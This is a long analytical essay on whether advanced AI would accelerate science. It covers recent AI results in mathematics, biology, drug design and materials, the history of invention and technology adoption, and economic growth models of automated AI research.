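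Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a sign error in one undermined the other two. The company also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven of them relevant; only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. No one has measured an error rate for the whole collection.

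Even a correct proof can be hard to use. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was more positive and found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

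In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to the company, the model took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, said only that it was "apparently" solved and that the proof needed review, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

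Fast thinking can greatly shorten the time needed to reach a verified theorem, but people may have to wait longer to understand it. How much that delay matters depends on how the result is used. A programmer can run a faster algorithm without knowing why it works, but a mathematician who wants to apply the idea behind a proof elsewhere has to understand the proof.

The work to date also supports the idea that many discoveries can still be made from the existing literature. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the later paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". An AI system can make this kind of discovery without new data, but the result is not evidence that AI can produce deep new concepts.

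### What AlphaFold changed in biology

AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades. It also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other, so these paired changes are clues to the shape.

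The main evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms in the 2020 competition, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The CASP organisers supplied the test proteins and scored the predictions, so the result doesn't rely on DeepMind's own testing.

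AlphaFold can now predict the structures of many proteins in minutes, while measuring one could take months or years. But its predictions have low confidence in some regions, and even confident predictions can be wrong in detail. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data and stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024).

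Research has sped up less than this saving in time might suggest. DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. More productive laboratories may have been more likely to adopt the tool, which would explain part of the difference. Because these structures were measured experimentally, the figure suggests that AlphaFold helped researchers do more experiments, for example by giving them a first model to fit to their X-ray data.

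Knowing a protein's structure is also only an early step towards a treatment. The structure may help chemists design a molecule that blocks the protein, but it doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

### An enzyme system with two accounts of its discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a research group in Copenhagen said in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

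If the group is right, the enzymes could still be new to science, but the case would be much weaker evidence that AI can make a biological discovery without people. The dispute resembles the one over GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, except that other researchers can look up a published proof but cannot easily find out what unpublished results someone gave a model in private. Measuring what Claude added would require a record of what the Copenhagen group knew beforehand and the full exchange with the model.

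### Drugs in clinical trials

Of the drugs with a claim to AI design, zasocitinib had advanced furthest by the end of 2025. This pill for the skin disease psoriasis had reached phase 3 trials, the last stage before approval. Whether it counts as AI-designed is debatable, because chemists developed it with software that relies heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning. Its owner, Takeda, began phase 3 in late 2023 and announced results in December 2025 from two trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. More than half of the patients taking the drug had at least a 90% improvement in their psoriasis after 16 weeks.

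Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a clearer case of AI design but has less evidence behind it. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The company took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for preclinical safety studies.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial that gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres (95% confidence interval 11 to 186) in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 (−116 to 76) in the 17 on placebo. The groups were so small that chance could explain much of the difference, and establishing that the drug works would take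 a larger and longer trial.

Human testing of rentosertib had begun by early 2022, and the phase 2a results came out in June 2025. Testing in people had already taken more than twice as long as the 18 months of design, and a phase 3 trial still had to follow. AI shortened the first part of the project, but most of the remaining time went to testing.

AI could also help by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail. Jayatunga and colleagues found some early evidence of this in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Between 80% and 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the historical average. In phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40% had passed. That is close to the historical average, but it is based on only about ten molecules. The high phase 1 rate may partly reflect the choice of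 familiar targets.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials have failed. If better drug design cut failures to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many successful drugs, but each would take as long to test as before.

Amodei argues that very effective drugs need less testing, and this is partly because their trials can be smaller. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Recruiting fewer patients takes less time, but it doesn't shorten the follow-up period.

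### Predicted crystals and the problem of identifying them

In materials science, AI has even more clearly shifted the bottleneck to testing. GNoME, another DeepMind system, searches for crystals that should be stable, meaning that their atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known compounds. It proposes candidates, a slower quantum calculation estimates their energy, and the results become training data for the next round.

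In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million new structures and judged about 381,000 of them to be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in a 2024 article and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes practical use unlikely. Others were small variations on known compounds.

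Chemists also may not be able to make a crystal that is stable in a calculation. The calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and perfect order, whereas a chemist has to find ingredients and a heating schedule that produce the compound before the atoms form a different one.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to automate that step. Software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated powders, and machine-learning models identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Szymanski and colleagues claimed in a 2023 paper in Nature that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It tested about 355 recipes, or 21 a day, far more than a chemist could manage alone.

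In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had not made any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two kinds of atom are mixed at random, whereas the predictions had put each kind in its own fixed positions. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the automatic analysis had not reliably distinguished them.

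The A-Lab showed that robots can make many inorganic powders without constant supervision, and its builders defended it on that basis. But its speed depended on an unreliable check of what it had made, and human chemists did the slow work of identifying the products after publication.

### An autonomous laboratory with a simpler target

Autonomous laboratories have done better when the result is easy to measure. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture taken from cells rather than in living cells. GPT-5 designed each batch of mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested it, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next.

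The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and OpenAI reported producing protein at a cost 40% below the previous best. Once GPT-5 had access to the internet and relevant papers, it set a new record in three rounds over about two months, or roughly three weeks a round. The model's reasoning took up little of that time. Most of the speed came from testing an average of 6,000 mixtures in parallel in each round, which reduced the number of rounds needed.

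People still had to handle supplies and improve the laboratory procedures. The experiments measured only one protein, which is easy to detect because it glows green, and another protein might need a different mixture. The published cost figures came from the two companies involved.

### Research questions without an automatic check

In the protein project, people chose the goal and supplied a clear measure of success. Many research projects begin without either. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. One question was about the structure of the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle.

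Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model and a separate budget for computing. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference on a question that human researchers had already studied, and those researchers then graded it. The researchers' papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

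The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent. An AI reviewer within the system rejected every draft over fifteen rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research.

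Choosing experiments badly can therefore waste the time that fast engineering saves. Those who argue that a superintelligence would invent rapidly assume it would choose experiments much better than humans do, but these agents chose worse than humans.

The sample was very small. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, so the problem is less likely to be a fault in one model or its software. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

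If the AI reviewer can distinguish good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better agents. The test could not show whether it can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

### How far these results apply to stronger systems

The rapid progress on Bloom's problems suggests that the failures may not last. A stronger agent might also avoid the mistakes reported in the Kirgis study, since human researchers often avoid them.

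These successes also don't establish how much more could be discovered with greater ability. Existing systems may have solved the problems that were easiest to reach by combining known ideas, and progress could slow once those run out. Or the systems may lack only a little judgement, and a modest improvement could make many more problems solvable. The number of problems solved so far is consistent with both possibilities, because nobody knows how difficult the unsolved ones are. As with benchmark scores, success in mathematics may also transfer poorly to other fields.

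In experimental fields, a much stronger system might need fewer measurements than AlphaFold or the Ginkgo project did, or it might design instruments that take them faster. But none of the systems so far has replaced a long clinical trial with a quicker test that doctors and regulators accept as equally reliable.

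## The historical record of invention and adoption

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the same office, according to (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025). Near-ties like this bear on Bostrom's premise that a shortage of brain power has been the main limit on invention. If inventions came from rare geniuses, a large supply of artificial geniuses should produce many more inventions. But if inventions came once the right knowledge and tools existed, a cleverer inventor might also have had to wait for that knowledge and those tools.

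### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Their examples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn thought the stock of earlier inventions explained most of these coincidences. Once people had boats and steam engines, for instance, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

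In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a lone discoverer usually has rivals who would have made the same discovery later, but who stop once they hear of it.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes a scientific genius as the equivalent of a "considerable array of other scientists". His example in the 1961 paper was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who shared at least 32 discoveries with a total of 30 other people. Without Kelvin, other scientists would probably have made those discoveries anyway, but it would have taken many of them. This supports the idea that more intelligence brings discoveries sooner, but it gives no reason to expect discoveries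 for which the groundwork is missing.

Merton also admitted that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed.

Lists of examples can't show how common simultaneous discovery is, because nobody compiles the discoveries that had only one author. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects attempts to measure the rate:

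- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.
- Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9% of proteins in a near-complete database.
- The US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014. This is about 0.02% of the patents from a comparable period.

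If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Most ordinary papers would therefore have no replacement for at least 20 years.

Important ideas attract more people. Papers on proteins that several teams solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, an illustrative figure from Clancy, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years is 12%. He concludes that the discovery of major ideas is robust, but the discovery of minor ones is not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody can see in advance, since few people look for them.

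The Cold War provides a rough test, because it kept Soviet and American mathematicians largely apart. After it ended, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Two large communities of able people had pursued different lines of research from much the same starting point. A machine that explored many more lines of research could find things that neither had found.

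The argument from coincidences to inevitability also has a gap. When two people of similar ability make a discovery in the same year, it must have been within reach that year, but a better thinker might have been able to make it much earlier. In 1816 the French doctor René Laennec invented the stethoscope by rolling up some sheets of paper to listen to a patient's heart, although doctors had had paper for centuries.

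### The transistor's missing materials

For other inventions, the idea came long before the materials. One example is the field-effect transistor, the switch that now carries out nearly all computing. The voltage on a metal plate controls the current through a nearby semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity less well than a metal.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1925 | The physicist Julius Lilienfeld files a patent in Canada that describes the principle. There is no good evidence that he built a working device. |
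| 1945 | William Shockley tries to build something similar at Bell Labs. The effect is far weaker than he calculated. |
| 1946 | His colleague John Bardeen proposes that electrons trapped at the surface shield the material inside from the voltage. |
| 1947 | Bardeen and Walter Brattain build a different kind of transistor from germanium, using purer material that came out of wartime radar research. |
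| 1955 | Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick accidentally grow a glassy layer on silicon at Bell Labs. Such a layer can tame the surface electrons. |
| 1959–60 | Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng use an oxide layer to make a working field-effect transistor. |

The working device came about 34 years after the patent. Manufacturers then took several more years to find out that traces of sodium made the transistors unreliable.

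A superintelligence might have saved some of this time. The Soviet physicist Igor Tamm had predicted electron states at the surfaces of crystals in 1932, so a better thinker could perhaps have diagnosed Shockley's problem more than a decade before Bardeen did. Researchers found the oxide layer by accident, and a deliberate search might have found it sooner. But Lilienfeld could not have made pure, clean silicon by thinking alone, because someone had to build the furnaces, measure the impurities and try again.

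### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

If the easiest inventions come first, each further step should take more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by measuring research productivity, which they define as:

research productivity = growth rate of the output ÷ effective number of researchers

They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so $10 billion of spending at a wage of $100,000 counts as 100,000 researchers. If crop yields grow by 2% a year with 1,000 researchers, and later grow at the same rate with 4,000, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

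The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Bloom and colleagues found declines in most of the other fields they studied.

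| Field | Measure of output | Annual fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Density of transistors | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Maize | Yield per acre | 6–10%, depending on which research counts | 7–11 years |
| Medicine | New types of drug approved in the US | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Whole US economy | Growth in productivity | 5.1% | 13–14 years |

The results for medicine depend heavily on how research is measured. For cancer, the study compared the years of life saved by better survival with the amount of research. Research productivity fell by 5.7% a year when the study measured research by clinical trials, but by only 0.6% a year when it used publications.

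One objection is that the measure uses percentage growth. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300, while doubling it on a chip with a billion transistors means adding a billion. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1971. Economists use percentages because many theories of growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep the economy growing at a constant rate. The chip figures are strong evidence against that assumption, but they don't show that researchers have become less useful.

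Another objection is that research may become less productive in each old field without becoming less productive as a whole, because engineers who run out of good ideas for steam engines can switch to electric motors. The decline across the whole economy partly answers this, but the national figures are imperfect. Productivity statistics can miss new or better products, and much corporate research aims at taking customers from a rival. The decline does not seem to be limited to the United States. Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up in which Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund applied the same approach to China and Germany and found falling research productivity in both.

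Declining research productivity would not by itself prevent AI from speeding up progress. Suppose the next 43 years of progress in chips would again require research effort to rise 18-fold. Making that progress in 4.3 years would take ten times the present effort at the start and 180 times at the end, but the total number of researcher-years would be the same. Millions of AI researchers might supply that effort, provided that they did not duplicate one another's work and no step had a fixed waiting time. The transistor's history suggests that some steps would have a fixed waiting time.

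### Factories and the electric motor

A working invention may also take decades to change an industry. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote when economists were puzzled that computers had not visibly raised productivity.

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose unusually fast during the 1920s.

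The delay came from the design of the factories. A steam engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to every machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor put it where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the rest, and owners could build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But owners with a sound building had little reason to abandon it, electricity was expensive at first, and architects and engineers had to learn the new designs through practice.

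A superintelligence in 1890 could presumably have designed the ideal electric factory in an afternoon. This would have eliminated the part of the delay in adopting electric power that came from people having to learn. A ten-year-old steam factory would still have been worth running, unless new factories were so much better that they drove the old ones out of business.

### Edgerton on technology in use

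The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that people misjudge technology because they focus on when things were new instead of when people used them. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 is famous for its tanks, but it also took about 600,000 horses. Corrugated iron and bicycles changed the lives of more poor people in the twentieth century than many celebrated inventions did.

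Edgerton also wants historians to compare each technology with the best alternative at the time. A railway's contribution is the gain from moving goods by rail instead of by canal or cart, which is much less than the value of all the goods it carried. By this standard, the number of AI discoveries is a poor measure of their importance. A new drug that works no better than an old one adds almost nothing, even if it was very hard to design.

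But some technologies matter without being widely used. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no country has used them in war since 1945, yet they have shaped world politics ever since. A superintelligence could make important discoveries in one laboratory while most businesses ignored it. Slow adoption is therefore much stronger evidence about how soon most people would feel the effects than about how quickly discovery could go.

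### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the lesson of electrification to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people and institutions control how quickly a technology spreads, so its effects take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption. A better model can appear within months, but a hospital must still find out whether a product based on it is safe, change how its staff work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They also doubt reports of record-breaking adoption, because these count people who have tried AI once as well as those who depend on it. About 40% of American adults had used generative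 AI by August 2024, but the same research implied that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

One reply is that AI could do the work of adoption itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. A capable AI system might rewrite a company's software, train its staff and answer their questions. It could also help found new companies with no old habits to change. Another reply is that AI has already spread quickly. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that many professionals began using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve.

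Survey data partly support both sides. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that only about 20% used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC went on sale, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. But this comparison favors AI, because people could use chatbots on computers, phones and networks that had taken decades to install.

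The share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI was much lower, at 5.7% in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Companies also adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in September 2023 to a little under 10% two years later. When the bureau later asked about AI use in any part of the business, the figure was nearly twice as high.

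In these numbers, AI adoption resembles the period when factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. Many people use AI for parts of their old jobs, but few organisations have rebuilt themselves around it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it doesn't refute the claim that AI could do the work of adoption, because the systems of 2025 could not reliably manage that rebuilding alone. A better test would be whether new companies that rely on AI from the start take customers from older ones much faster than electric factories did.

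### How well people have forecast technology

People have sometimes predicted inventions decades ahead. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. The British writer Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communications satellites about 19 years before one reached the orbit he proposed. Epoch AI uses these favourable cases to support its proposal for engineering studies of future technologies.

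Both men worked out what physics allows, which is easier than predicting when someone will build it. Clarke wrongly expected his satellites to need crews, partly because the vacuum tubes in their radios would burn out. He did not foresee that transistors would make the crews unnecessary.

A fair test of forecasting has to score every prediction on a list written in advance. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) did this with 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of experts judged about 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Forecasters in 1967 could extrapolate the falling cost of computing, and few other technologies had such a steady trend.

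The futurist Ray Kurzweil extends trends of this kind to technology in general. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones and so produce endless exponential growth. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong had volunteers score 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. The volunteers judged more than half plainly false, a worse record than that of his predictions about 2009.

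*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces such reasoning back to the American historian Henry Adams. Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, generalised this into a law of acceleration and applied it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Sceptics have made similar mistakes in the other direction. The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to American internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at around 72%. It has since passed 90%, though Modis had warned that his figure was notional. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, and small errors in the data can greatly change the estimate of where the curve will flatten.

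Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over transformative AI is mainly about philosophy and history, and that technical expertise cannot settle it. They are right that fitting a curve to past data doesn't prove that a trend will continue. But evidence can inform parts of the dispute. Engineers can estimate how long a material takes to purify, and doctors can estimate how long a drug trial must last. Albright's result also suggests that some fields are more predictable than others, which a purely philosophical disagreement would not explain.

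### What the record implies for a different kind of inventor

According to the Society for the History of Technology, Ogburn treated mental ability as nearly constant over recorded history. That assumption was sensible for explaining why people invented more in 1900 than in 1500, since tools and knowledge had changed far more than brains had. But if mental ability hardly varied, the record can't show what much better brains would do.

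Effort has varied much more, and it has sometimes greatly sped up invention. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later, after building industries to produce the uranium and plutonium. Even human beings can therefore invent faster than they usually do. Yet governments have funded research on fusion power since the 1950s, and no commercial fusion power station exists.

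The dependencies between past inventions are more likely to hold for a superintelligence than the average speed at which people made them. A steamboat needs an engine, and Lilienfeld's transistor needed a clean semiconductor surface, no matter who designed them. A better inventor might get through each stage faster, skip some, or find a design that needed different materials. The dates in the record include the time people spent pursuing wrong ideas, raising money and waiting for others to take an interest, and historians have no reliable way to subtract it.

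## Economic models of growth driven by automated research

In the past, the number of researchers grew slowly, and a new invention did little to increase it. If AI systems did AI research, each improvement would enlarge the workforce that produced the next one. Good predicted that this feedback would cause an intelligence explosion. Economists have adapted their models of long-run growth to work out when the feedback would accelerate progress and when it would fade.

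*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on an explosion driven by better software running on a fixed stock of chips, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, if AI with expert ability needed no more computing to run than today's systems. The computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. Chan and colleagues think the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers that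 leading AI companies employ. A software improvement that halved the computing needed for each task would double the automated workforce without new chips.

### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and others have since applied to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which technology, A, improves. In models of AI research, A usually stands for efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. L is research labour, and δ is a constant representing researchers' productivity.

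The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

Bloom and colleagues found that ideas were getting harder to find in most of the fields they studied. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly this happens. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the growth rate they can achieve falls by about 24% each time technology doubles.

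Now suppose that AI supplies all the labour. The amount of labour is then the stock of computing, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) if computing is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

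Economists often express this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.25, doubling that effort makes AI about 2.4 times as efficient. The automated workforce then grows by the same factor, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. So growth accelerates if r exceeds 1.

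Growth accelerates when r, the ratio of λ to β, is greater than 1, but it can accelerate slowly. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so the difference between λ and β determines how much technology must improve before the growth rate doubles. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.25 and technology must improve 1,024-fold. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is still 1.25, but a 32-fold improvement is enough.

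Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. This exponent is greater than 1 whenever λ/β is, but the two numbers generally differ, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one r stands for.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines several estimates of AI efficiency. On average, the computing power needed for a fixed result fell about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled slightly faster than staff did, which gives an r of 1.07.

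Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the table's estimates for language models and computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues produced the one for chess programs.

| Technology | Central estimate of r | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

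Chan and colleagues use estimates from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the three, the plausible range extends well below 1. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they stress that the data are limited and the models simplified.

They also calculate how fast an explosion could be. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so the growth rate rises by about 31% with each doubling of efficiency. Efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. If AI research were fully automated, r stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

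This result depends heavily on the value of λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. In Ord's version of the model, λ cannot be greater than 1. With r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and nearly four years if λ were 0.5. Growth rates like those Tadepalli uses can determine the ratio of λ to β but not either value separately.

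The estimates of r may also be too high. The data come from a period when AI companies greatly increased their computing every year, and some software improvements work well only with a lot of computing. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, there might be fewer gains like this.

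On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Counts of researchers are also unreliable. Ho and Whitfill counted the people publishing papers in a subfield, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped.

### Tasks that do not speed up

The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, but research consists of many different tasks, and AI may speed up some much more than others. Suppose a project needs two equally important tasks, and AI makes people ten times as productive at one but doesn't change their productivity at the other. The harmonic mean of 10 and 1 is a more realistic estimate of the project's speedup than the ordinary average, which is 5.5. The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of their speedups, which gives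 2/(1/10 + 1/1), or about 1.8.

With any number of equally important tasks, the harmonic mean gives the same result as Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy applied to science. If one task in a hundred never speeds up, a 100-fold gain on the other 99 raises total output about 50-fold, and a 1,000-fold gain raises it about 91-fold. The limit is 100-fold. In general, if a share s of the tasks never speeds up, the maximum gain is 1/s.

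The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of argument to AI in 2017. They showed that automation could in principle lead to explosive growth, but that tasks which are essential and hard to improve might prevent it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, develop the argument and call such tasks "weak links". Their formula for total output is:

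Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5, the formula gives the harmonic mean, apart from a constant. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if output on some tasks is infinite.

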